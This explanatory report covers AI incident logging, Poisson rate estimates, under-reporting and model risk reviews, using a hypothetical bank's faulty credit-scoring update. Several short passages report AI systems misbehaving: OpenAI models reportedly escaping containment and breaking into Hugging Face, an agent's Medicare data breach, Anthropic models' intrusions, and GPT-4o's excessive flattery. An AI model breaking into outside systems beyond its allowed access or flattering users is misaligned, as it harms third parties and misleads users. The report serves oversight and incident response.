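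The provider may also have changed the system since the incident. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three unrelated changes to its coding product Claude Code, each affecting different users at different times. Users reported "wildly different symptoms", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the changes did not affect the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. An engineer who tried to reproduce a complaint through that interface would have found nothing wrong.

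Changes can also interact. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company said afterward that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. Testing each change alone could miss such a cause.

Banks often know little about these changes because vendors may withhold code, data and methods, as the Federal Reserve notes in its 2026 guidance. A bank can require its provider to announce every change, label each output with a version number and keep old versions available. It can also run the same set of invented applications through the system every day. If the results change without an announced update, staff should open a log entry.

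### Grouping events and agreeing on causes

Events with a shared cause belong together in an investigation even if their harms differ. The AI Incident Database groups a new event with a known one as a "variant" only if the causes, harms and AI system are all similar. Under that rule, the bank's exposed files and rejected applicants would stay separate, although one update caused both. In a company's log, it is better to keep separate entries and give them a common cause number. The bank can then count the people each event affected and find the repeated causes that matter under rules such as DORA's.

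The cause must be specific. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A broad category such as "unfamiliar conditions" would group the crashes together and hide the need for two repairs.

People also disagree about categories. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

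kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two reviewers each blame the model in 80% of cases, they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Causes tend to be harder to classify than harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed. Coders can also agree well overall but poorly on particular categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled organisations' responses to incidents and agreed substantially overall, but their agreement score for measures against conflicts of interest was only 0.17.

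Written rules help reviewers classify the causes of incidents consistently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers labelled a trial sample, discussed their disagreements and refined their rulebook before classifying 156 incidents at an AI service. A later check of 31 incidents gave a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. However, the engineers used only four broad categories of cause, and a finer set would probably produce more disagreement.

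A rulebook should also specify whether to classify incidents by cause or by harm. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), invented legal citations could count as either a model error or a legal liability. Both reviewers chose legal liability, which is more useful to a lawyer than to an engineer looking for similar errors. Recording cause and harm in separate fields avoids having to choose.

Automatic labels need checking too. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* describes the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but the harm field on the same page lists only economic, property and reputational harm. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records after consulting more detailed sources. They also found that an AI agent had reportedly deleted a television series, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed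 the loss to human error.

### Candour, privacy and lawsuits

The records that best explain a failure often contain personal information. Anthropic acknowledged that during its 2025 investigation, its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies may also delete such records before anyone suspects an incident. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default retention period in 2025 was 30 days. That would be too short for an incident like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to record. Longer retention makes sense for agents with access to money, medical records or outside systems, where incidents discovered late would do the most harm.

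The incident log itself needs much less personal data. The bank can identify the 46 applicants by reference numbers and keep their files elsewhere, where only the investigators can access them.

Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a frank log entry may help a claimant. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The number in 2021 was probably small, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

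Sending everything through lawyers offers limited protection from disclosure in court. In the United States, legal privilege generally covers communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. An incident log has an obvious business purpose, so a company should assume a court may read it.

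The safest approach is to record facts precisely and completely. Engineers need to know, for example, that "the bank did not test version 6.2 before installation". A legal conclusion such as "the bank was negligent" does not help them repair the system and belongs, if anywhere, in separate advice from a lawyer. The log should still contain the facts behind each decision not to report. Entries can refer to staff by role, and Turri suggests that channels that remove identifying details would encourage engineers to describe failures more fully. Once a lawsuit is likely, the organisation generally has to preserve relevant records, even those its privacy policy would otherwise require it to delete.

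## What incident counts can and cannot show

An incident count means little without the volume of use over the same period, measured in decisions, hours, miles or users. If the hypothetical bank's scoring system makes 2 million decisions in the second quarter of 2028, and the incident log for that quarter contains four wrongful-rejection incidents with separate causes, the observed rate is 2 per million decisions.

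The faulty update in January rejected 46 people, but it counts as one failure when the bank estimates how often such failures occur. Treating the rejections as 46 independent events would make the bank far too confident in that estimate.

### The range around a rate

A system with a constant failure rate still has good and bad quarters, so the true rate could be well above or below 2 per million. If incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly n incidents is

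P(n) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) / n!

where μ is the expected number, the true rate multiplied by the volume of use.

After comparing many ways to describe such counts, Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, recommends an interval that Garwood published in 1936. The lower limit is the rate at which four or more incidents would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. The upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. For n incidents and a volume of use V:

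lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2n) / 2V

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2) / 2V

Here χ² is a value of the chi-squared distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate from a probability and a number of degrees of freedom. For four incidents, the two values are 2.18 and 20.48, so the interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 per million. The free R function *poisson.exact*, described in R Documentation, calculates intervals for a single rate and for the ratio of two rates.

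As Porter explains, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repetitions. The 95% is therefore a property of the method, not the probability that this bank's rate lies between 0.5 and 5.1, which also depends on what the bank believed beforehand.

If the log contains no incidents, the bank can still calculate an upper limit on the incident rate. When the expected number of incidents is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. The "rule of three" therefore puts the 95% upper limit at 3/V after V decisions with no incidents. For 2 million decisions, the limit is 1.5 per million. A new system with no incidents in 10,000 decisions could still have a rate as high as 300 per million.

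| Incidents | Decisions | Observed rate per million | 95% range per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | 0 | 0 to 1.5 (upper limit only) |
| 4 | 2 million | 2.0 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| 9 | 2 million | 4.5 | 2.1 to 8.5 |
| 40 | 20 million | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

Chance matters much less for the continuous harms that Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance levels for. If a chatbot company counts 490,000 affected users a week, chance would typically shift that count by only about 700 (its square root), so a small change in the definition of harm would change it far more.

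### Whether a rise is more than chance

In the third quarter, the bank logs nine incidents in another 2 million decisions. The rate has more than doubled, but the two ranges in the table overlap widely.

A better check is to ask how often chance alone would produce such a split. If the true rate stayed the same, each of the 13 incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter, like the toss of a coin. The probability that nine or more fall in the third quarter is

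(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 0.13

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 heads in 13 tosses. A rise at least this large would therefore occur about 13% of the time without any change in the system. The third quarter would have needed 12 incidents to bring this probability below 5%.

If the volumes differ, the chance that an incident falls in the later quarter is that quarter's share of all decisions. With 4 million decisions in the third quarter, that share would be two-thirds, and the bank should expect about nine incidents. Approximate methods are less reliable for such small counts. The pooled formula in Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 2-Sample Poisson Rate* gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the bank's original figures, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

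A result of 0.13 also does not show that the system is unchanged. The bank has too few incidents to tell a real doubling from chance. If the counts were 40 and then 90, almost the same ratio would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 comparisons.

The bank can learn more by comparing the third quarter with a fixed limit. Suppose it approved the system on the assumption that it would fail at most 2 times per million decisions. The bank should expect no more than four incidents a quarter on average, and the probability of nine or more would be about 2%. This comparison is more sensitive because only the incident count is subject to chance. But if the bank has 50 models that are all exactly at their limits, about one will produce a result this unlikely every quarter by chance.

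These calculations should not delay the response to a serious event. The January update rejected 46 applicants, which is only 23 per million if the bank made 2 million decisions that quarter. But it rejected every applicant of the affected nationality, and would have kept doing so until somebody fixed the fault. One incident can prove that a fault exists and will recur. The same applies to an AI agent that breaks into an outside company's systems, because the developer would learn little of use by waiting for a second break-in.

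### More reports from the same system

A log contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so the number of reports depends on three things:

expected reports = true rate × volume of use × chance of being reported

If a bank's AI system causes 5 incidents per million decisions and staff record 40% of them, they will file four reports on average over 2 million decisions. If a new alert helps staff notice and record 80% of incidents, they will file eight on average, even though the incident rate has not changed. A manager who looked only at the count would wrongly conclude that the system had become twice as dangerous.

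The bank can check for this if its log shows how staff noticed each incident. Suppose the new alert started in July and was the only source for five of the nine incidents in the third quarter. The older channels found the other four, the same number as in the second quarter.

Something similar appears to have happened in US hospitals. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had clinicians search medical records for harm caused by care, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured it. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) reports that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events in the OIG's 2012 report and 49% in its 2025 report. Because hospitals captured more of the harm, their own records could have suggested that it was rising steeply, even though the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered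 harm barely changed between the two underlying studies, from 27% to 25%.

### How much goes unrecorded

The later OIG study is a good model for measuring under-reporting because the reviewers looked for harm in patients' records instead of relying on the hospitals' reports. In a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, they identified 299 harm events. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events and had captured only 94, or 35%. The OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals replied in 2023, so some staff may no longer have been able to find out.

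Staff did not consider 46% of the events that hospitals missed to be harm, and 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this largely to narrow definitions of harm. A loan officer who regards a wrong refusal as an ordinary part of lending would leave the same kind of gap in the bank's log.

Even captured events were often not reported outside the hospital. Maxwell found that federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to an outside body, but that they had reported only five. Those numbers are too small for a precise rate, but two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

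Estimates of the share of incidents that get reported vary widely. *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions, cites research in which incident reports covered 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review that put the figure for voluntary reporting at about 4%. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. A bird strike is a distinct physical event that often leaves marks, whereas a borrower rejected by mistake may never learn of the error.

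The bank therefore cannot use a correction factor from another field. Four recorded incidents would imply about 100 actual incidents if staff recorded 4% of them, but only four or five if staff recorded 91%.

### Estimating missed incidents from two sources

The bank can estimate its own recorded share if two separate sources cover the same period. Suppose that over two years, applicants' complaints reveal 30 wrongful-rejection incidents and loan officers' checks reveal 20, with six found by both. Complaints thus picked up six of the officers' 20 incidents, or 30%. If complaints also picked up 30% of all incidents, the total is 30 divided by 0.3:

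estimated total = (30 × 20) / 6 = 100

The two sources together contain 44 different incidents, so about 56 are missing.

This calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an incident found in one source is no more or less likely than any other incident to appear in the second. The assumption often fails. Applicants may complain about the same obvious errors that officers notice, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If complaints come mainly from online applicants and officers check mainly branch applications, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate also depends heavily on a few records. It would be 150 with four shared incidents and 60 with ten.

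A more dependable approach is to look for errors directly and then check which ones people reported. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) checked how much of the harm that reviewers had identified in 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals also appeared in staff reports, complaints and legal claims.

Random checks would work poorly for the bank because its incidents are rare. At 6 incidents per million decisions, each affecting one applicant, a random sample of 10,000 files would probably contain none. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem and often use triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, to choose which charts to review. The bank could similarly review refusals of applicants with high incomes and no missed payments. This would find more errors per file than random checks, but the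 error rate in those files would not apply to applicants in general.

### Combining test results with incidents

Suppose the bank's validators ran 2 million simulated applications before launch and found two wrongful rejections with separate causes, a rate of 1 per million. The bank can update this estimate as incidents arrive instead of discarding it.

The usual method describes the uncertain rate by a gamma distribution with two numbers, a and b. In this example, a is the number of failures seen so far and b is the volume in which they occurred. The average estimate is a/b. After n incidents in a further volume V, the new estimate is

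(a + n) / (b + V)

| Evidence | Failures (a) | Decisions in millions (b) | Estimated rate per million | 95% range | Probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 2.8 | 9% |
| Plus second quarter | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 19% |
| Plus third quarter | 15 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.9 | 77% |

If the bank accepts the starting estimate, it can read these ranges directly as probabilities about the rate. The last column indicates that the system probably fails more often than the bank assumed when it approved the system. The coin-toss comparison was about whether the system got worse between the two quarters, which remains uncertain.

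The starting estimate needs checking because a large, unrealistic test can outweigh real incidents. If the validators had run 20 million simulated applications and found 20 failures, the estimate after the third quarter would be only 1.4 per million, even though the system had failed 13 times in 4 million real decisions. Simulated applicants may lack the unusual documents and foreign addresses that cause problems in practice. One remedy is to give the test less weight. Counting each simulated decision as a tenth of a real one turns the original test into 0.2 failures in 0.2 million decisions and raises the final estimate from 2.5 to about 3.1 per million.

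The bank can allow for under-reporting in the same formula. If staff record 40% of real incidents, 4 million decisions count as only 1.6 million fully monitored ones. The test volume needs no adjustment if the validators checked every simulated result. The estimate becomes 15 divided by 3.6, or about 4.2 per million.

### Groups that report harm unusually often

An average rate can hide a group that fares much worse than others, as it did in January. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such groups by comparing each group's share of individual reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If one nationality makes up 5% of loan applicants but 40% of complainants, it is overrepresented among complainants by a factor of eight.

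The test has to cope with reports that arrive one at a time and with many possible groups. In the version that performed best overall, each group has a score that starts at 1. Every new report multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (x − β × s)

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not, s is the group's share of applicants, and β is the degree of overrepresentation that would cause concern. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each report counts. The test flags a group when its score reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

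Suppose the bank monitors 20 groups, accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and wants to know whether a group with 5% of applicants makes up more than 10% of complainants (β = 2). The test flags the group if its score reaches 200. With λ fixed at 0.5, each complaint from the group multiplies the score by 1.45, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.95. If 18 of the first 45 complaints come from the group, its score is about 201, which is enough to flag it. Dai and colleagues adjust λ after each report to speed up detection. The bank can check the scores after every complaint without increasing the risk of a false alarm, unlike with ordinary statistical tests.

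Under-reporting does not distort this comparison if it affects all groups equally, because only the shares matter. If groups differ, the bank must assume how much their reporting rates differ. Suppose the flagged group files twice as many reports per applicant as the average, and at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event. Its true risk of harm is then at least 2 / 1.25, or 1.6 times the average. The method is weakest for people who rarely complain, for instance because they do not speak the bank's language. They could suffer the most harm without being overrepresented in the reports.

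Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, someone had to suspect myocarditis before selecting those reports.

The second trial was closer to the bank's problem. It used records of about 183,000 loan refusals by three large US mortgage lenders in 2019, together with simulated complaints. The aim was to find, among 115 groups, those in which applicants with healthy debt levels were refused unusually often. Depending on who was assumed to complain, the test needed on average about 400 to 640 complaints with β = 1.2 and about 4,600 to 16,400 with β = 1.8. The groups it flagged first had a clearly higher risk, but a faster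 version of the test sometimes flagged groups whose risk was barely above average. Because the complaints were simulated, how real applicants would behave remains untested.

A bank with a few dozen complaints a year would seldom get an answer this way. It has a record of every decision, so it can more quickly compare refusal rates by group directly, as its analyst did in January. The method is more useful to a regulator or consumer organisation that receives complaints but cannot see the bank's data.

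### Why public databases cannot give failure rates

Public AI incident databases, which draw mainly on press coverage, lack most of the data these calculations require. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that adding up the entries gives only approximate frequencies of news events by type and severity. The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues gathered are therefore a large collection of examples, and they can't be converted into an incident rate without a figure for volume of use.

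Suppose a database lists 50 incidents for a chatbot with 500 million users and five for a rival with 10 million. The rival has a tenth as many entries but five times as many per user. Even that comparison may understate the difference, because journalists pay more attention to famous products. If they were five times as likely to cover a failure of the first chatbot, the rival would actually have 25 times as many incidents per user.

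News coverage also favours certain kinds of failure. In April 2025, users posted so many funny or alarming examples of ChatGPT's excessive flattery that OpenAI noticed and withdrew the update that caused it. Dai and colleagues observe that this problem affected nearly everyone and was easy to illustrate, while many serious flaws affect a small group in ways that don't make for popular posts.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The number of entries can double because systems fail more often, because more people use them, because newspapers assign more reporters to AI, or because a database's editors or software get faster at finding articles. Gailmard and colleagues attribute the wider problem to the lack of any standard mechanism for tracking how people use AI and what happens as a result.

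One well-documented case in a database is still enough to show that a particular failure is possible. The bank's validators could search for earlier incidents in which credit systems misread foreign documents and add those cases to their tests. To learn how often its own system makes the same mistake, the bank needs its own incident log and a count of the decisions that system has made.

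## How an incident log changes a model risk review

Much of the evidence in a model risk review comes from comparing the model's predictions with what later happened. In lending, a bank can make this comparison only for the people it lent to, because it cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid. It learns of wrongful refusals mainly from complaints, staff overrides and direct checks, so the reviewers need the incident log.

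### What US bank supervisors recommend

SR 26-2, the guidance that US regulators the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued in April 2026, distinguishes a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from factors such as the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and on the importance of the model's purpose.

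An incident usually changes the estimate of inherent risk. The hypothetical bank's faulty update in January 2028 disproved the assumption that the provider's updates would handle every country code, although it did not increase the size of the bank's loan portfolio. The log can also change the estimate of materiality. For example, it might show that a branch has started setting interest rates with a score that the bank approved only for accepting or refusing loans.

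| Part of the guidance | Meaning | What an incident log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Risk from the model's complexity, assumptions, inputs and data | Assumptions that failed in use |
| Materiality | How much depends on the model, and for what purpose | Unapproved uses and the number of people affected |
| Effective challenge | Critical analysis by experts with enough independence and influence to get changes made | Facts that the model's owner cannot easily dismiss |
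| Outcomes analysis | Comparison of the model's outputs with real outcomes | Errors that leave no outcome to compare, such as wrongful refusals |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks that the model still performs as expected when customers, data or markets change | Failures that no performance measure tracked |
| Model inventory | Information about each model, for managing risk individually and in aggregate | Each model's incidents, and faults in components that several models share |

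The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also does not call for an incident log, so a bank could follow all of it and still have its incidents scattered across complaint files, engineers' tickets and emails.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The January incident was trivial by that measure, because the bank risked losing little more than the interest on 29 loans. A bank that also wants to protect applicants must record the harm to them and weigh it separately in the review.

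SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to govern them through their general risk management. The agencies planned to request information on how banks use these systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). That bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models.

The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year and for contingency plans in case a vendor's service failed. The revised guidance sets no fixed interval and does not explicitly require such plans, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. If a bank responds by reviewing a model only every three years, an incident may be the only event that reopens the model's approval before the next review.

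The definition of a model is also narrower and excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The country-code table that caused the January refusals is, by itself, a fixed rule, but the bank should still review it as part of the scoring system because an error in the table can determine who gets a loan.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, is more specific about when a bank should reopen an approval. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, lists five events that should prompt an independent review: a new model, a modification, a performance breach, a significant change in data, and a scheduled date. The January update changed the software and the table of country codes, so under this guideline the bank should have reviewed it whether or not anything went wrong.

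The Canadian list does not mention incidents or complaints, though many would count as performance breaches. However, OSFI's reasons for retiring a model include a severe failure, repeated monitoring breaches and excessive overrides. A bank can tell whether overrides are excessive only if it has recorded them.

The UK has more detailed expectations for what should follow a failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks and certain investment firms with approval to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A firm that finds a significant deficiency should consider restricting the model or prohibiting particular uses, and should track the repair in its model inventory. The regulator also wants firms to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same limitation are a sign of flawed design.

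Singapore's guidelines are the newest and have the broadest scope. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and expectations on life cycle controls and capabilities take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management*. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

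| | US | Canada | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | April 2026 | May 2027 | May 2024 | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Main scope | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions | Firms with approved internal capital models | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion; AI and machine learning covered | Models covered regardless of technology | Included |
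| Models from vendors | Understand, validate and monitor them despite limited access | Same guideline applies, with a separate risk rating for each | Validate to the firm's own standards | Institution stays accountable |

All four texts set out principles or expectations instead of detailed legal rules, but only the US agencies promise not to criticise a bank for non-compliance alone. The texts also define a model differently. OSFI kept its definition broad when respondents asked for a narrower one. The definition includes a model's data inputs, so it would clearly cover the country-code table.

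### Monitoring and reassessment in the EU

The hypothetical bank is in the EU, where the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep monitoring it and managing its risks. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Under Article 9, the provider must use the results to look for risks it had not identified, adopt measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider then repeats the process with the changed system.

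Article 9 is among the postponed high-risk rules, and Article 72 has little practical effect until those rules apply. Once they do, Article 26(5) will require deployers to monitor their systems and inform providers where relevant. Providers depend on this information because a fault that appears once at each of 30 banks may look like an accident to each bank.

The bank still needs its own review after the provider has judged a risk. The provider might accept the risk because it is small across all its customers, even if the bank has many applicants from the group that the fault affects.

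Developers of the most capable models have more specific commitments if they have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Code, as reproduced by Zacherl, requires them to consider serious incidents as they continuously assess a model. Depending on what they learn, they must widen or deepen that assessment, or repeat the full process of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

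Signatories must also reassess their safety framework, which describes how they manage these risks, at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. One example in the Code is a serious incident or near miss, involving their own model or a similar one, that probably indicates an unacceptable risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could therefore require other developers to reassess their frameworks.

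The reassessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the next 12 months and whether the company has followed it. If the company changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. But the company decides whether an incident is grave enough to require an early reassessment.

### Triggers for an unscheduled review

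Supervisors mostly leave the exact triggers to each organisation, which should set them before an incident, because afterwards the model's owner has an interest in calling it minor. The following table is illustrative. Its numbers do not come from any regulator, and a bank would need to adapt them to each model.

| Event | Review starts within | Limit in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Incident that the bank or provider must report by law | 1 day | Stop the affected type of decision |
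| Same wrong result for every member of a group | 1 day | Return to the previous version or send cases to staff |
| Daily test results change without an announced update | 1 day | Staff check a sample of decisions |
| Serious incident at another organisation using the same system | 5 working days | None, unless the bank has the same version |
| Two incidents or near misses with the same cause in 12 months | 10 working days | No new updates, except urgent security fixes |
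| Overrides of one type of decision at twice their usual level for a month | 10 working days | Staff check a sample of those decisions |
| At least a 75% probability that the failure rate exceeds the approved limit | 20 working days | Depends on which applicants are affected |
| Corrective action more than 30 days overdue | 20 working days | Restrict the function that needs repair |

Sensitive triggers will produce false alarms, particularly at a bank with dozens of models. A short first review can deal with most of these, and a full revalidation is needed only if the first reviewer finds a reason for one. Triggers can also discourage reporting, because a manager who knows that a second entry will reopen an approval may choose not to log it. The bank can check for this by comparing the log with records of complaints and overrides that the manager does not control.

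### The steps of the January review

The bank must first decide whether to limit the system, and it must do so before it knows the cause. It should choose the narrowest limit that reliably stops the harm. In January the bank went back to version 6.1 the day after it noticed the refusals. An older version may contain faults that the update was meant to fix, so the reviewers should read that version's log entries before relying on it.

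The reviewers then compare the incident with the assumptions behind the original approval. Suppose the bank approved the system on four assumptions:

- it would wrongly reject applicants in at most two incidents per million decisions;
- the provider would test every update adequately;
- staff would quickly notice unusual refusals;
- the simulated applicants used in validation resembled real ones.

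The January incident contradicts the assumptions about updates and staff, because the provider's tests did not catch the missing country code and staff did not notice the refusals all weekend. It provides little evidence about the normal failure rate. If the approval file does not state its assumptions, the reviewers have to reconstruct them and should record the omission as a separate weakness.

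The reviewers can now change the system's risk rating. Suppose the bank had rated the system's inherent risk as medium and its materiality as high. The bank should raise the inherent risk rating to high, because the system depends on updates that the bank cannot inspect and the provider did not test properly. A new alert for unusual refusals reduces the risk that remains after controls, but does not make the system simpler or more reliable. OSFI expects inherent risk to determine how often and how thoroughly an institution reviews a model, so adding controls should not make the reviews less frequent or less thorough.

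Next, the reviewers look for other models that share the faulty component. Under the Canadian guideline, an inventory should record each model's dependencies. If the bank's credit-card model uses the same country-code table, the reviewers should test it immediately, even if nobody has complained.

The bank also turns the failure into a permanent test. It is better to run 20 invented applicants with every country code, changing nothing else, than to rerun the 46 rejected applications, which would catch the same missing code but probably not a different one. With about 250 codes, the test needs about 5,000 applications. If a code changes a decision, the provider must give a lawful reason or fix the fault.

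Someone independent of the system's owner should approve the repaired version. Before that, the bank can run it alongside version 6.1 for two weeks without acting on its results. At 2 million decisions a quarter, this would cover about 300,000 real applications, and staff could examine those where the two versions disagree. The approval should state what evidence the bank will need to show that the repair worked, and the date it will check.

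A policy change is justified if the same weakness has appeared before. The January incident and the 2027 near miss together point to the bank's practice of installing updates without testing them, which may affect all its models. The bank therefore bans untested vendor updates, except for urgent security fixes, which it may install with closer monitoring and test afterwards.

### The bank's decision in October 2028

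The repaired system returns to use, but the log records four wrongful-rejection incidents in the second quarter and nine in the third. The earlier calculation gave a 77% probability that the failure rate exceeds the approved limit of two per million. That probability is high enough to trigger another review under the illustrative table.

Suppose the reviewers now find that eight of the 13 incidents involved foreign identity or income documents, although only 5% of applications include them. The faults were technically different, but the validators' simulated applicants had hardly any of these documents. The incidents therefore contradict the assumption that the simulated applicants resembled real ones.

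| Applications, April to September 2028 | Decisions | Incidents | Rate per million | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With foreign documents | 200,000 | 8 | 40 | 17 to 79 |
| All others | 3.8 million | 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 3.1 |

For applicants with foreign documents, the observed rate is 20 times the approved limit. The reviewers chose this group after seeing the incidents, which can make a chance pattern look meaningful, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. For everyone else, the observed rate is consistent with the limit, though the true rate could be somewhat higher.

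| Evidence for keeping the system | Evidence against keeping it |
|---|---|
| Failures are rare in 95% of applications | The overall rate probably exceeds the approved limit |
| A new alert may explain the rise in the third quarter | The log probably misses some incidents |
| The January fault has a tested repair | Faults have again fallen mainly on foreign applicants, which may be unlawful discrimination |
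| The bank has no evidence that loan officers would make fewer mistakes | The provider will not explain how the system reads documents |

Withdrawing the system completely would be hard to justify without knowing how often loan officers wrongly refuse people. The bank has never measured this, and should start by having a second officer recheck a sample of their refusals. But keeping the system unchanged would mean accepting a known fault that mainly affects foreign applicants, and a low average failure rate is no defence if the resulting refusals amount to unlawful discrimination.

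The bank therefore keeps the system but restricts it. The system may still approve applicants with foreign documents, but it may not refuse them because a document or identity check has failed. A loan officer decides those cases. If there are 3,000 a quarter and each takes ten minutes, they take 500 hours, or about one full-time employee's work.

If one of the eight incidents involved a misread income figure instead of a failed check, this restriction would have prevented only the other seven. To catch that one too, officers would have to examine every refused application with foreign documents, which would take about ten employees if there are 30,000 a quarter. The bank decides against this, but it requires the provider to fix the misreading of income figures, and it tells refused applicants how to request a human review.

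The approval expires on 31 March 2029. Renewal requires the provider to supply a version that passes a new set of tests with foreign documents. If the provider does not, the bank will stop using the system for all applications with foreign documents. It will do so sooner if another fault affects a whole group.

Officers must log every case in which they overturn the system's result. Otherwise the incident count will fall because people are correcting the system's results, and the bank may conclude that the system has improved.

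The bank can tell fairly soon from incident counts whether the next version is better. At the old rate, it would expect four failures a quarter among applications with foreign documents, and the chance of a quarter with none would be only about 2%. But to show that the rate is below two per million, the bank would need about 1.5 million decisions without a failure, which would take nearly four years at 100,000 such applications a quarter. Its decision in March will therefore have to rely mainly on tests and direct checks of refusals.

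### What developers changed after their incidents

OpenAI took several of these steps after the Hugging Face break-in. It searched older runs and found the Medicare breach. It also expanded its monitoring and restricted network access.

The network restriction is probably the most robust of these changes. It can stop an agent from reaching an outside system whatever the agent's reason for trying, whereas a monitor has to detect the behaviour first.

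Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure, which is a strong reason to start a review when another organisation has a serious incident.

Incidents have led developers to change how they test and approve models. Before OpenAI released an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and released the update because its other results looked good. It later said it would add such tests and block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence was only qualitative. Anthropic's tests missed quality problems that same year, so the company said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

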